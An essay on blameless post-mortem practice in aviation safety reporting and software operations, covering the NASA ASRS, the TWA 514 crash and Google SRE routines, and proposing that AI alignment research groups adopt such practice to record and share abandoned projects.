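# Blameless post-mortems from software operations and aviation, applied to research organizations

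## What a post-mortem is and why alignment groups might want one

A post-mortem is a written analysis of a failure that covers what happened, why, and what will change. Engineers who run large online services write post-mortems after outages, and investigators of air accidents and hospital errors produce similar documents under other names. A blameless post-mortem looks for the conditions that contributed to the failure without accusing or punishing the people involved.

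This example is invented, and it comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. A five-person team at a non-profit spends a year on a detector meant to read a language model's internal activity and flag when the model is lying. The detector works well on the kinds of questions the team used to build it and badly on every other kind. By the seventh month, the results are poor enough that two team members want to stop. The director moves everyone to another project in the twelfth month. The group's annual report covers two papers on other subjects and doesn't mention the detector. The following spring, a university laboratory wins a grant to build almost the same detector from the same sort of data.

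Aviation and software operations have routines in which people describe their own part in a failure without being punished for it. The proposal is that alignment groups borrow these routines and use them to write down dead ends such as the detector and share them with whoever might start the same work next.

### The terms

Google's book on site reliability engineering (SRE), the practice of running large software services with engineering methods, includes a chapter called *Postmortem Culture*. The chapter lists the usual contents of a post-mortem: the incident, its impact, what people did to contain it, its root causes, and follow-up actions meant to stop it from happening again.

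An incident is an event that harmed or threatened a service, flight or project and that someone singles out for analysis. At a company meeting in 2014, a Google engineer described pushing out a software release after thorough testing. An unexpected interaction took down a critical service, but he reversed the change and the service was back within four minutes. In European air law, "incident" covers only occurrences short of an accident, while hospitals and software companies also use the word for events that did damage. The wider sense suits research better because research has no close equivalent of a crash.

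A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. On 7 July 2017, controllers at San Francisco cleared Air Canada flight 759 to land on a runway, but the crew lined up with the taxiway beside it, where four airliners were waiting to take off. *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the aircraft's altitude as 100 feet when it passed over the first airliner. The crew broke off the landing and came within about 60 feet of the ground before climbing away. The report is in effect a post-mortem, even though nobody was hurt and the aircraft was undamaged.

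The response to that report also shows how easily a finding about causes turns into a verdict on people. The board named the crew's lack of awareness as the probable cause, and the Flight Safety Foundation opened its news item by writing that the lack of awareness "was to blame". *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which governs air accident investigation in the European Union, tries to prevent this in its definition of causes, which states that "the identification of causes does not imply the assignment of fault".

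In research, a negative result is the outcome of a sound experiment that did not find the effect its designers hoped for, and a dead end is a line of research that a group abandons because it did not deliver what the group started it for. The two often occur together. "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research", a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is a clear example of a negative result but only arguably of a dead end, since a team can lower a method's priority without giving it up. (SAEs, or sparse autoencoders, are tools for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that a person can interpret.) The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists the post among DeepMind's outputs.

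A negative result and a dead end can also occur separately. A negative result may settle one small question within a programme that goes on for years. The detector team reached a dead end but may never have run a test clean enough to count as a negative result, which is one reason a journal for negative results would not have recorded the dead end.

Not every line of work that fades away is a dead end. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists 323 events across 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, including directions that merged into the mainstream and others that faded out. It reports that funding and research attention rarely moved together and that one tended to trail the other by years. A direction can therefore lose its researchers without anyone having judged it a failure.

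Avoidable effort is work done on a dead end after the evidence available at the time justified stopping. In the invented case, the last five months may count as avoidable effort, but the first seven do not, because nobody could have known the answer without doing some of the work.

### Who employs, funds and judges alignment groups

An alignment group is a team in a company, non-profit or university that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have such teams, as do the non-profits Redwood Research and FAR.AI. The field is small, though estimates of its size depend on who is counted. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents, twice its author's estimate for 2022. Arb Research, which produced the survey mentioned above, guessed at more than 500 "in some sense" for a single activity,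 the routine tuning of models' behaviour inside the companies. The two figures are unlikely to both be right unless they cover different people.

When a team works inside a company, the employer holds most of the power. It pays salaries, decides promotions, and can block publication of a result. It may have less control over what people work on. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers will work on what they want to.

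Non-profits and many university groups depend on grants, and by far the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and one $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation.

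Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares the main funders as of 1 November 2026. Manifund, itself a platform for grants, warns that many of the figures are best guesses and that some money appears in more than one row. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own because it adds up two whole funds. A selection:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who decides |
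|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Staff; usually the investigator and one approver |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Mostly wealthy donors, on staff recommendations |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Two donors, advised by twelve part-time recommenders |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Its own staff; no route for AI safety applications |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Several donors, advised by part-time evaluators |
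| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Individual grantmakers and donors; proposals are public |

These funders have separate rows but share some donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, also funds $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026 and contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn, who funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund before Moskovitz joined him in 2026, covers the other $34 million of that round and also contributes to Lightcone Commons. Each pool has its own advisers, so pools with the same donors can still make different decisions. But a group that loses one funder's confidence may well find that the next funder it approaches depends on the same donors. Larger groups can spread this risk across several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters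 for the non-profit's 2025 commitments.

AI companies also fund outside research. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the AI Safety Fund. The Forum, an industry body founded by those four companies, now manages the fund. Governments fund research too. The UK AI Security Institute leads *The Alignment Project*, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Manifund lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the programme's backers. An academic may therefore depend on money from a company whose models she studies.

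On 3 October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to the researcher John Wentworth, three days after announcing it, because it considered some of his public statements contrary to its values. It had already paid out an earlier grant to him. The case shows that a funder can act within days on what a grantee has written in public. It is not evidence that funders punish people for admitting a failed project, because the dispute was not about one.

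Peers are the remaining judges, and in this field they judge much of the work outside journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a parallel system in which young researchers train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the community. The founders of *An Alignment Journal* are preparing a more formal, peer-reviewed outlet that would pay reviewers and publish their names with their reviews. For now, a researcher's standing depends heavily on how colleagues receive posts and preprints.

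Some of those colleagues also control funding. The evaluators at Lightcone Commons include Richard Ngo and Nate Soares, both known for their writing on alignment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for approving fast grants. A colleague who reads about a group's dead end may later assess its grant application.

### Learning, warning and judging

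People write up failures for several purposes, which call for different documents. If the detector team wants to learn from its year, it needs the order of events: what the early results looked like, who doubted them, and why the doubts took five months to change the plan. Much of that is useless to outsiders, and some of it is private. To warn the university laboratory, the team could write a few pages covering the method, the data, the tests the detector failed, and the team's best guess at the reason. Those pages don't need names, but they have to appear before the laboratory starts. A director or funder does need names, to judge whether these people did well or badly compared with others who could have had the money.

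The US Army keeps these purposes apart in the discussions its units hold after an exercise or operation. Under *After Action Reviews*, a one-page fact sheet from Army Operational Knowledge Management, units may keep lessons that concern only themselves but should share most others with the whole Army. A review "should not judge individual success or failure". The sheet also includes a warning from the management writer Peter Senge that nearly every corporate attempt to copy the practice has failed because people reduced it to a "sterile technique". Senge gives no count there, so this is an experienced observer's opinion rather than a measured failure rate.

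Alignment researchers publish much of their informal work on LessWrong, a forum that has a page defining the genre. That page, *Postmortems & Retrospectives*, recommends retrospectives both as a chance to grade one's own decisions and the reasoning behind them and, when published, as a way to help others learn. Grading oneself is gentler than being graded by an employer, but employers and funders can read the grade once it is public.

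English hospitals separate learning from blame more strictly. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* bars its learning work from apportioning blame or determining culpability. If an incident raises doubts about someone's ability to do the job, the employer or a professional regulator may take up the matter, but NHS England requires that response to run "entirely separately". The European Union similarly requires aviation safety investigations to stay independent of any proceedings over blame or liability.

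NHS England also excludes the question of whether an incident was preventable from its learning work. That exclusion doesn't fit research well, because to count avoidable effort, someone has to judge when the detector team had enough reason to stop, which comes close to asking whether the loss was preventable.

Blameless practice is meant to help a group learn and to warn others, and it deliberately excludes judging performance. People writing a post-mortem at Google identify contributing causes without blaming any person or team, and they assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. Aviation's reporting systems also promise not to punish certain errors that people report, but under the rule known as just culture, this protection doesn't cover recklessness or deliberate harm.

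Google keeps performance management out of post-mortems except to reward people. It advises managers to recognize those who write good post-mortems, and the engineer with the four-minute outage received two small cash bonuses from colleagues for his quick and level-headed response. Alignment groups could copy this fairly easily. The hospitals' separate channel would be harder to reproduce, because when a grant-funded group publishes a post-mortem, the people who will decide on its next grant can read it.

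## How aviation collects reports of error and investigates accidents

In the early 1970s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, was best placed to remove a hazard that a pilot had run into, but it could also suspend the pilot's certificate for having run into it. Alignment groups have a milder version of this problem with their funders. Aviation's solution, reached after a crash and a failed first attempt, was to send the reports to a different agency.

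### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 bound for Washington National diverted to Dulles airport because of snow. When it was at 7,000 feet and 44 miles out, a controller cleared it for an approach to runway 12 and gave no altitude limit. The captain told his first officer, who was flying, that 1,800 feet was "the bottom", but that figure applied only closer to the airport. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 727-231*, the captain noticed during the descent that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the stretch they were on. The crew discussed this and decided that the clearance overrode the chart. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

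Six weeks earlier, another crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (copy hosted by the FAA, 2022) doesn't name that crew's airline, but NASA's *ASRS*, a short history of the reporting system that followed, identifies it as United. In January 1974, United had started a programme that let pilots report their own errors anonymously, and had promised not to punish them. The crew reported their mistake through it, and United sent all its pilots a notice about the mistake.

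According to the Board's report, the airline also contacted the Dulles tower, which short versions of the story leave out. The airline's representative believed afterwards that controllers would now clear flights for this approach about 30 miles out and watch them on radar when they had time. The airline then went through the chart with several of its pilots, found that each of them read it correctly, and decided that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA. The blameless reporting scheme had worked inside one company, but TWA's pilots still knew nothing about the warning.

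Missing reports were only part of the problem. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967. TWA, whose aircraft later crashed, wrote to the FAA in July 1970 about clearances that gave no altitude, and described the situation as potentially disastrous. The FAA cautioned its controllers that December but cancelled the caution the following June. At the public hearing after the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known of any possible misunderstanding. The Board rejected this testimony and listed the FAA's failure to act on a problem it had known about for years among the contributing factors. A reporting system would not have fixed that failure, because the FAA already had TWA's written warning.

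Other witnesses at the hearing testified that pilots and controllers were not reporting unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. They said the FAA should set up a system that gave immunity to people who reported.

### Why the FAA handed the reports to NASA

The FAA acted within months, and its offer was generous on paper. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), if anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the agency would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved. The exceptions were reckless operation, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crimes and accidents. But the reports went to a study group at the FAA's own headquarters. Reporters could tick a box on the form to request anonymity, though the FAA promised it only as far as the law allowed.

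The 1975 programme failed. Eisenbraun's legal history, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), attributes much of this failure to earlier dealings between the FAA and the people it regulated. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA had collected reports of near collisions in the air with a promise of immunity. It withdrew the promise after about a year, reports dropped sharply, and it abandoned the scheme. Pilots and aircraft owners who had helped with the FAA's work on near collisions also believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. Most of their organizations opposed the 1975 programme.

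NASA became the intermediary, an independent body that receives reports and has no power to punish the people who make them. Scientists at its Ames Research Center in California were already studying human error in flight, and the agency wanted the data. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The unions and owners' associations obtained two changes before they would recommend the system to their members. The database would not name airlines or give the make or model of aircraft. NASA kept aircraft types out until 1995.

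The number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, according to congressional testimony that Eisenbraun cites. He reads the increase as apparent support for immunity, but the FAA had offered nearly the same immunity the year before with little result. The larger change was that the reports now went to NASA instead of the FAA. The effect of that change is also hard to isolate, because the pilots' and controllers' organizations began urging their members to report at the same time.

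### What happens to a report

A pilot who has made an error, such as flying through an assigned altitude, fills in a form on paper or online. Most of the form is boxes to tick and space for a narrative, with a strip at the top for the pilot's name, address and telephone numbers. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators have their own versions, and anyone who only witnessed an event may also file a report.

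Hooey (2021), then the system's director, explained in *Aviation Safety Reporting System* that two analysts read each report within three days. The senior analysts are current or former specialists in flying, air traffic control, dispatch or maintenance, each with over 30 years' experience. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the Safety Board and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. The form warns people not to use it to report crimes or accidents. At least in the system's early years, the staff did not screen reports for violations of the FAA's ordinary rules.

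The analysts also match reports of the same event so they can compare, for example, a pilot's account with a controller's. If something is unclear, they telephone the reporter. In 1979, they judged a call necessary for about 16% of reports and reached about 70% of those people. NASA asks for names so that analysts can call and ask why a mistake had made sense at the time, which they couldn't do if the reports were fully anonymous. Eisenbraun thought reporters also learned something by having to explain themselves.

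NASA then de-identifies the report. It stamps the identification strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Analysts edit the narrative by hand, deleting the names of people and companies and anything else that might identify the reporter, and making dates and times less exact. The de-identified report goes into a public database, where users run more than 21,000 searches a year. The FAA states that the system has never had a breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

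When a report describes a hazard that can be removed, NASA alerts whoever can remove it. In one early case, a controller cleared a pilot flying at night near Las Vegas to descend to 3,500 feet, then gave him a heading. The pilot had to ask at least three times before anyone told him that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, and NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure. The error resembled the one that destroyed Flight 514, but this time two reports were enough to bring it to the regulator's attention.

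Not every alert leads to a change. In the system's first three months, according to Billings, the physician who helped found it, NASA received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alert bulletins. It had replies to 108 of them, and in 70 cases somebody was taking action. By 2021, the total had passed 6,800 alerts and lesser notices. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that the system neither monitors nor demands corrective action, because even a slight appearance of bias could make people less willing to report. This neutrality leaves the system with no way to make the FAA act if it ignores an alert, as it ignored TWA's letter in 1970.

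Pilots see the results in *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter that prints extracts from reports so that readers can learn from other people's mistakes. In the early 2000s, NASA was mailing it to more than 80,000 people. The agency considers sharing these lessons far more important than gathering and storing reports efficiently, partly because people keep reporting when they can see that someone has used their reports.

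### What the waiver covers today

A pilot who files an ASRS report gets two protections. The first is a regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, which bars the FAA from using the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, except where accidents or crimes are concerned. The FAA can still open a case if it learns of the same violation from another source, such as a witness.

The waiver of sanction is for that situation. Its current terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular that the FAA still lists as active. The agency may find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension of the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

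- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

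The returned strip is proof that the report was filed. The 1975 terms explicitly excluded recklessness and gross negligence. The current terms depend on whether the violation was inadvertent, which is one way to draw the line that just culture requires. The FAA says it is lenient because filing a report shows a "constructive attitude" that tends to prevent further violations.

The immunity is limited. A finding of violation still stands, and it disqualifies the pilot from another waiver for five years. Air traffic controllers come under a separate programme. The immunity applies only to FAA penalties, and nothing in the circular stops an airline from disciplining a pilot who has admitted a mistake.

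### The 1979 dispute

The original waiver was broader, and within three years the FAA wanted to be rid of it. Langhorne Bond, the agency's head, announced in a speech on 16 March 1979 that he would end what he called "blanket immunity". (Eisenbraun's main text dates the speech to May. His footnotes give March, which must be right, because a House subcommittee held a hearing on the plan on 3 April.)

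Bond proposed to keep the reports anonymous and drop only the waiver. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. His main evidence was that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while the waiver had prevented another 116, or about a quarter of its cases. He added that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. He also thought little would be lost by dropping the waiver, since his regional directors told him that the system had produced no significant information that the FAA didn't already have.

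The system's defenders responded with their own figures. John Winant, who chaired its advisory subcommittee, cited 16,000 reports in under three years, more than 11,000 of them involving human error, and gave the waiver most of the credit. Congressman John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee, reviewed the blocked cases. He found that in about 28% of them the FAA had failed to ask NASA within the 45-day limit whether a report existed, and that in another 40% the FAA's equipment or procedures were at fault. If he was right, the waiver itself was responsible for only about a third of the blocked cases. The system's managers also examined some 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. Of those, 21 concerned deliberate acts or other matters that the waiver had never covered, so the FAA could have pursued them anyway.

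Burton's figures considerably weaken Bond's complaint, but they don't show how many people would have stopped reporting without the waiver, and nobody in the dispute could measure that. Bond argued that the loss would be small because six in ten reports of human error came from an observer or a third party. But many pilots did not trust the FAA enough to read its proposal carefully. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association told his members that the agency would use their reports to build cases against them, which the plan expressly ruled out. Such a misunderstanding could have reduced reporting whether or not the fear was justified.

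Under pressure from Congress, Bond delayed the change and negotiated with the advisory subcommittee. The compromise narrowed the waiver. A report had previously protected everyone involved in an incident, but now it protected only the person who filed it. That person also had to prove they had filed it and have a clean record since the programme began. The FAA would no longer drop its investigation when it learned of a report, and could record a violation without punishing it. In return, the ban on using the reports themselves, previously an agreement between two agencies, became part of the federal regulations.

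Writing the following year, Eisenbraun expected several people to report each incident, because each person now needed a receipt. He worried that pilots with a past violation would stop reporting because they had nothing to gain. Reporting did not collapse. NASA had been receiving a little over 5,000 reports a year at the time of the dispute, and by 1997 it was receiving 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997).

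That growth shows that the system could work with a narrower waiver. It is a weaker measure of how many more incidents came to light, because two pilots who each file for their own protection produce two reports of one event. Bond's original plan never took effect, so it is also unclear whether confidentiality would have been enough without any waiver. Denmark, which changed its law on reporting in 2001, offers a more direct before-and-after comparison.

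### What the numbers can and cannot show

The number of reports has kept rising from about 38,000 a year in the early 2000s. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, more than 10,000 now arrive in a typical month, and over 2.3 million have been submitted since reporting began. Some of the increase probably comes from airlines and the controllers' programme, which now pass on reports from their own systems.

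The number of reports does not measure how often things go wrong. NASA warns that some groups know the reporting system better than others or are more willing to use it, and that NASA cannot fully identify or measure the resulting bias. Near collisions may seem to cluster in one area only because pilots there are more inclined to report them. A count shows only that at least that many events took place.

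The mix of reporters shows how large the distortion can be. An analysis of about the first 14,000 reports found that controllers had sent 44.5% of them. In March 1996, according to NASA's *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons* (1996), an issue of the newsletter, controllers sent 83 of 2,568 reports, about 3%, while airline pilots sent 1,815. It is implausible that controllers had almost stopped making or seeing errors.

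Each report is also only one person's account. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that the agency does not verify the reports. The FAA adds that some people file to reduce their culpability after breaking a rule, though it believes this has become less common. It advises against using the data to determine trends, although in 1979 the system's advisers regarded detecting trends as one of its greatest strengths. The reports are still useful for learning that a hazard exists and how competent people ran into it.

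### Reporting inside an airline

United's 1974 programme has many successors. In an Aviation Safety Action Partnership (ASAP), an airline, its pilots' union and the FAA agree that pilots who report errors to the company receive limited immunity from the FAA. An internal programme can catch problems too specific for a national system to catch, and the airline can design its own remedy.

NASA also describes the drawbacks. Worries about legal and financial liability can distort an internal investigation, and a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or helps a competitor. Other airlines learn nothing from an airline's reports unless it shares them, which was the problem in 1974. Most ASAP programmes support sharing their data with ASRS. NASA has an interest in recommending the national system it runs, but the case of Flight 514 supports the recommendation.

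Counts from these programmes are also hard to interpret. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), which covers a scheme for charter operators, records a fall from 210 reports in January 2025 to 146 in June. The review lists safer flying, the end of winter and lower participation as possible explanations, but it is impossible to tell from the counts alone which of these caused the fall.

### How investigators handle an accident

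A pilot who reports an accident to ASRS gets no waiver, and the report goes to investigators with the pilot's name on it. One practical reason for this difference is that accident investigators depend much less on volunteers. A near miss may leave no evidence except the memories of the people involved, whereas a crash leaves wreckage, recordings and witnesses whom investigators can call to a hearing.

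The European rule that keeps safety investigations separate from proceedings over blame has a worldwide counterpart in Annex 13 to the convention that founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Annex 13 makes preventing further accidents the sole objective of an investigation. In the United States, the Safety Board investigates and makes recommendations, while a separate agency, the FAA, writes the rules and punishes violations. Eisenbraun calls the Board's method "tutorial rather than punitive". The separation also leaves the Board free to criticize the FAA, as it did after Flight 514.

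In that investigation, the Board's staff read out the last 15 minutes of the flight data recorder and used the cockpit voice recording to follow the crew's reasoning. They found no sign of a mechanical fault or illness. They also looked at other flights that day and learned that an earlier pilot, cleared for the same approach without an altitude limit, had avoided the problem by asking the controller for one.

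The Board then asked why the crew had knowingly descended to 1,800 feet over terrain almost that high, and why the clearance had not included a limit. It traced the crew's decision to a practice that had developed over decades. As radar improved, controllers had begun to steer aircraft off the published routes and below the published altitudes, using minimum altitudes that pilots could not see. Pilots had come to assume that a controller would not clear them into a hill, but in this case the controller assumed that the crew was navigating for itself.

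In its statement of probable cause, the Board cited the crew's decision to descend, attributed that decision to unclear procedures, and added that the captain should still have seen from the chart that 1,800 feet was unsafe. The FAA's account condenses this into a finding that placed "primary responsibility" on the pilots. The Board did not use that phrase in its statement, and it named the FAA's own inaction as a contributing factor. The Flight Safety Foundation condensed the Board's finding on Air Canada flight 759 in much the same way.

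The Board made 14 recommendations. The FAA changed its rules on approach clearances and gave controllers an automatic warning when an aircraft strays from its expected altitude. The FAA also lists the incident reporting system among the results of the accident. It ranks as most significant the alarm that warns the crew when the ground is coming up too fast, which it required on all airliners by December 1975.

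## How software teams run a blameless post-mortem

Software companies have no equivalent of NASA or the Safety Board. The engineers on duty during an outage usually write the report themselves, and their employer, who could punish them, reads it. A company can therefore start holding blameless post-mortems without waiting for a regulator, but its engineers have to rely solely on its promise not to use their accounts against them.

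### Allspaw's case against punishment

John Allspaw of Etsy, an online marketplace, explained in 2012 why a company should give its word and keep it. He wrote the essay for Etsy's engineering blog and later reposted it as *Learning from Failure at Etsy* on his own site, Kitchen Soap. In it he described a cycle that begins when a company punishes a mistake:

1. An engineer does something that contributes to a failure.
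2. The company punishes, shames, blames or retrains the engineer.
3. Engineers and managers trust each other less.
4. Engineers stop giving details of what they did and saw, and work in ways that protect themselves.
5. Managers know less about how people really do the work, and engineers know less about hidden conditions that could cause a failure.
6. Errors become more likely.
7. The cycle starts again.

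Allspaw included retraining in the second step because it also treats the engineer as the faulty part, though many managers would consider it a kindness.

To stop the cycle at the fourth step, Etsy wanted engineers to be able to describe without fear what they did and when, what effects they observed, what they expected, what they had assumed, and how they understood the order of events at the time. Server logs can show much of what an engineer did and when. Expectations and assumptions exist mostly in the engineer's memory, and an engineer who fears punishment has good reason to leave them out. Etsy needed those expectations and assumptions to find what Allspaw called the second story, which explains why an action made sense to the person who took it.

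Allspaw denied that this frees engineers from accountability. They still have to explain what they did, and they help design the remedy because they know more about their own error than anyone else. He said most engineers he knew found this worthwhile. The cycle is plausible and based on his experience and safety research, but he gave no figures on how often it occurs in companies.

### Google's routine, step by step

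Teams at Google decide before anything breaks which incidents will need a post-mortem. Common triggers are downtime beyond a set threshold, any loss of data, an on-call engineer having to step in, a slow recovery, and a failure of the monitoring software, which usually means a person found the problem first. Anyone with a stake in an incident can also request a post-mortem. Setting the criteria early lets everyone know when to write one and avoids spending time on trivial incidents. Fixed triggers probably also make the request feel less like an accusation, since nobody has to pick out a colleague's mistake.

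The people involved then write a draft together in a shared document that others can comment on. A later workbook from Google recommends including everyone who took part in the incident, because a team writing alone can easily overlook contributing factors. It also recommends a single owner responsible for getting the document finished. Speed matters because people forget details and those affected by the outage will start to imagine their own explanations.

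The draft contains a timeline, an estimate of the impact, the causes and the action items, which are specific changes the group commits to make. The timeline gives everyone the same sequence of events to explain. Google wants the impact in numbers, even rough ones, because a team that can't measure a problem can't tell whether it has fixed it. The causes determine which changes are worth making. Every action item has a named owner because people are less likely to finish work that isn't assigned to anyone.

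Senior engineers review the draft to check whether the team has kept the important data, looked deeply enough for causes, and prioritized the fixes appropriately. Google considers an unreviewed post-mortem almost worthless. A review can also catch blaming language before the rest of the company sees it.

The team then shares the post-mortem as widely as is useful and stores it in Google's searchable repository, which holds thousands of post-mortems dating back to 2009. Google leaves out anything that could identify a user. It does not hide engineers' names, so they rely on their colleagues not to blame them. NASA, by contrast, removes pilots' names before publishing their reports.

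Circulating post-mortems doesn't ensure that people read them, so Google features a post-mortem of the month in a newsletter, and some of its offices have reading clubs that discuss old ones. In an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune, new engineers act out a past incident while the person who led the original response watches.

The last step is to reward people publicly. Google advises managers to reward completing action items as well as writing good post-mortems, since rewarding only the writing could leave more and more repairs unfinished. Twice a year, Google holds a week for closing action items and gives small gifts to the engineers who close the most.

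### The Shakespeare outage

Google's *Example Postmortem* is a completed template for an invented outage. News breaks that someone has found an unknown Shakespeare sonnet, and traffic to a Shakespeare search engine rises 88-fold. People search for a word in the sonnet that Shakespeare used nowhere else, and those searches fail. Each failed search uses up a little of a resource that the servers need and never releases it. Normally so few searches fail that nobody notices, but now the servers run out of the resource and crash in every location.

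The outage lasts 66 minutes, from 14:54 to 16:00, and loses an estimated 1.21 billion queries but no revenue. The document attributes it to the surge and the leak together, neither of which anyone chose that day. The template has sections for what went well, what went wrong, and where the team got lucky. Google uses the last of these for near misses. In this case, a mailing list of Shakespeare enthusiasts had a copy of the sonnet, so an engineer could add it to the index quickly.

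Each of the nine action items has an owner, and the team has completed three. Six of the nine are meant to prevent a recurrence, for example by fixing the leak. One is to schedule a practice run of a similar failure.

The response includes a mistake. At 15:21, two engineers, jennifer and docbrown, decide to add servers. At 15:32, jennifer sends more traffic to the enlarged clusters, and a minute later they start to fail as well. The next entry in the sample reads, "found order-of-magnitude error in whiteboard calculations for instance count increase". A blaming version, invented here, might read, "Jennifer and docbrown got their sums wrong by a factor of ten and crashed the service again."

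Most entries about what people did name the person, but this one doesn't. A colleague could still guess who did the calculation, but the wording turns the discussion towards what would help the next team. Under "what went wrong", the engineers write that they are out of practice with this kind of failure, and the practice run and new instructions both address that. By Allspaw's standard, though, the sample lacks detail here, because it records actions and effects minute by minute but omits what the engineers assumed when they did the calculation. A reader therefore can't learn how the error came about.

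### A bad post-mortem and a good one

Google's workbook compares two accounts of a real outage. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers in an outside facility where Google keeps machines that relay traffic. The automated process erased the rack's disks and then failed at a later step, so they ran it again. On the second run, the list of machines to erase was empty because the first run had already erased them. The software treated the empty list as "no restriction" instead of "no machines", and within minutes it erased the disks of every such relay machine in the world. Users' requests went to Google's main data centres instead, and few people noticed the slight delay during the two days it took to reinstall the machines.

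Google wrote the bad version as an illustration. The good version is the post-mortem its engineers actually produced.

| | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Holds one engineer solely responsible and uses phrases such as "careless ignorance" | Describes gaps in the system's design |
| Impact | Gives only the duration | Gives the duration, traffic levels and other measurements, with links to the data |
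| Action items | Include making people "less error-prone"; all have the same priority and only one has a tracking number | Each has an owner, a priority and a tracking number |
| Publication | Four months after the incident | Less than a week after the incident closed |

The bad version's advice about people would have left the software able to erase everything again, no matter who operated it. One of the good version's action items is to add an alert for when more than a certain share of machines goes out of service, and anyone can check whether the team has done it. Google reports that a similar incident three years later did much less damage because of these repairs, but it gives no figures for that incident, so readers can't check the size of the improvement.

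Blame also enters through conversation. In one of the workbook's examples, an engineer who missed a training session is slow to run a command, which prolongs the outage. A colleague asks the engineer's manager why the manager isn't making sure everyone finishes the training. The missed session still comes up in the rewritten exchange, but the colleague now suggests requiring the training before anyone goes on call, and adds that a service shouldn't depend heavily on training that people forget under pressure.

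### What the facilitator does

Announcing that a meeting is blameless is not always enough. In Code for America's *From Accident to Investment*, a practitioner recalls that many post-mortems felt truly blameless after such an announcement, but some did not because guiding the conversation takes skill. Allspaw (2015) warned in *PostMortem Facilitation*, a workshop announcement, that a badly led meeting could do cultural and technical damage. When Etsy (2016) released a guide based on four years of training its own staff, he acknowledged that his 2012 essay had offered no practical guidance.

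*Debriefing Facilitation Guide* (Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg, 2016) assigns the meeting to a neutral facilitator who had no part in the incident. The people closest to the event draft a timeline, and the facilitator reads it before the meeting and invites everyone it mentions. The facilitator also talks privately with the people colleagues would usually blame, to learn what worries them and to remind them that their decisions look embarrassing only in hindsight.

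During the meeting, the facilitator asks "how" questions rather than "why" questions. Allspaw and colleagues found that "why" tends to draw out defensive explanations and evidence for a story the questioner already believes. If an engineer says that something seemed a little off, the facilitator asks what the engineer was seeing at the time. If an engineer took a service offline, the facilitator asks what other options there were and what pressure the engineer was under. If somebody calls a decision obvious, the facilitator asks whether it was obvious to everyone in the room. Google's workbook similarly replaces "who" questions with "what" questions. The "how" questions in Allspaw and colleagues' guide are still meant to gather much the same information as Allspaw's original essay, which asked engineers to say why they acted as they did.

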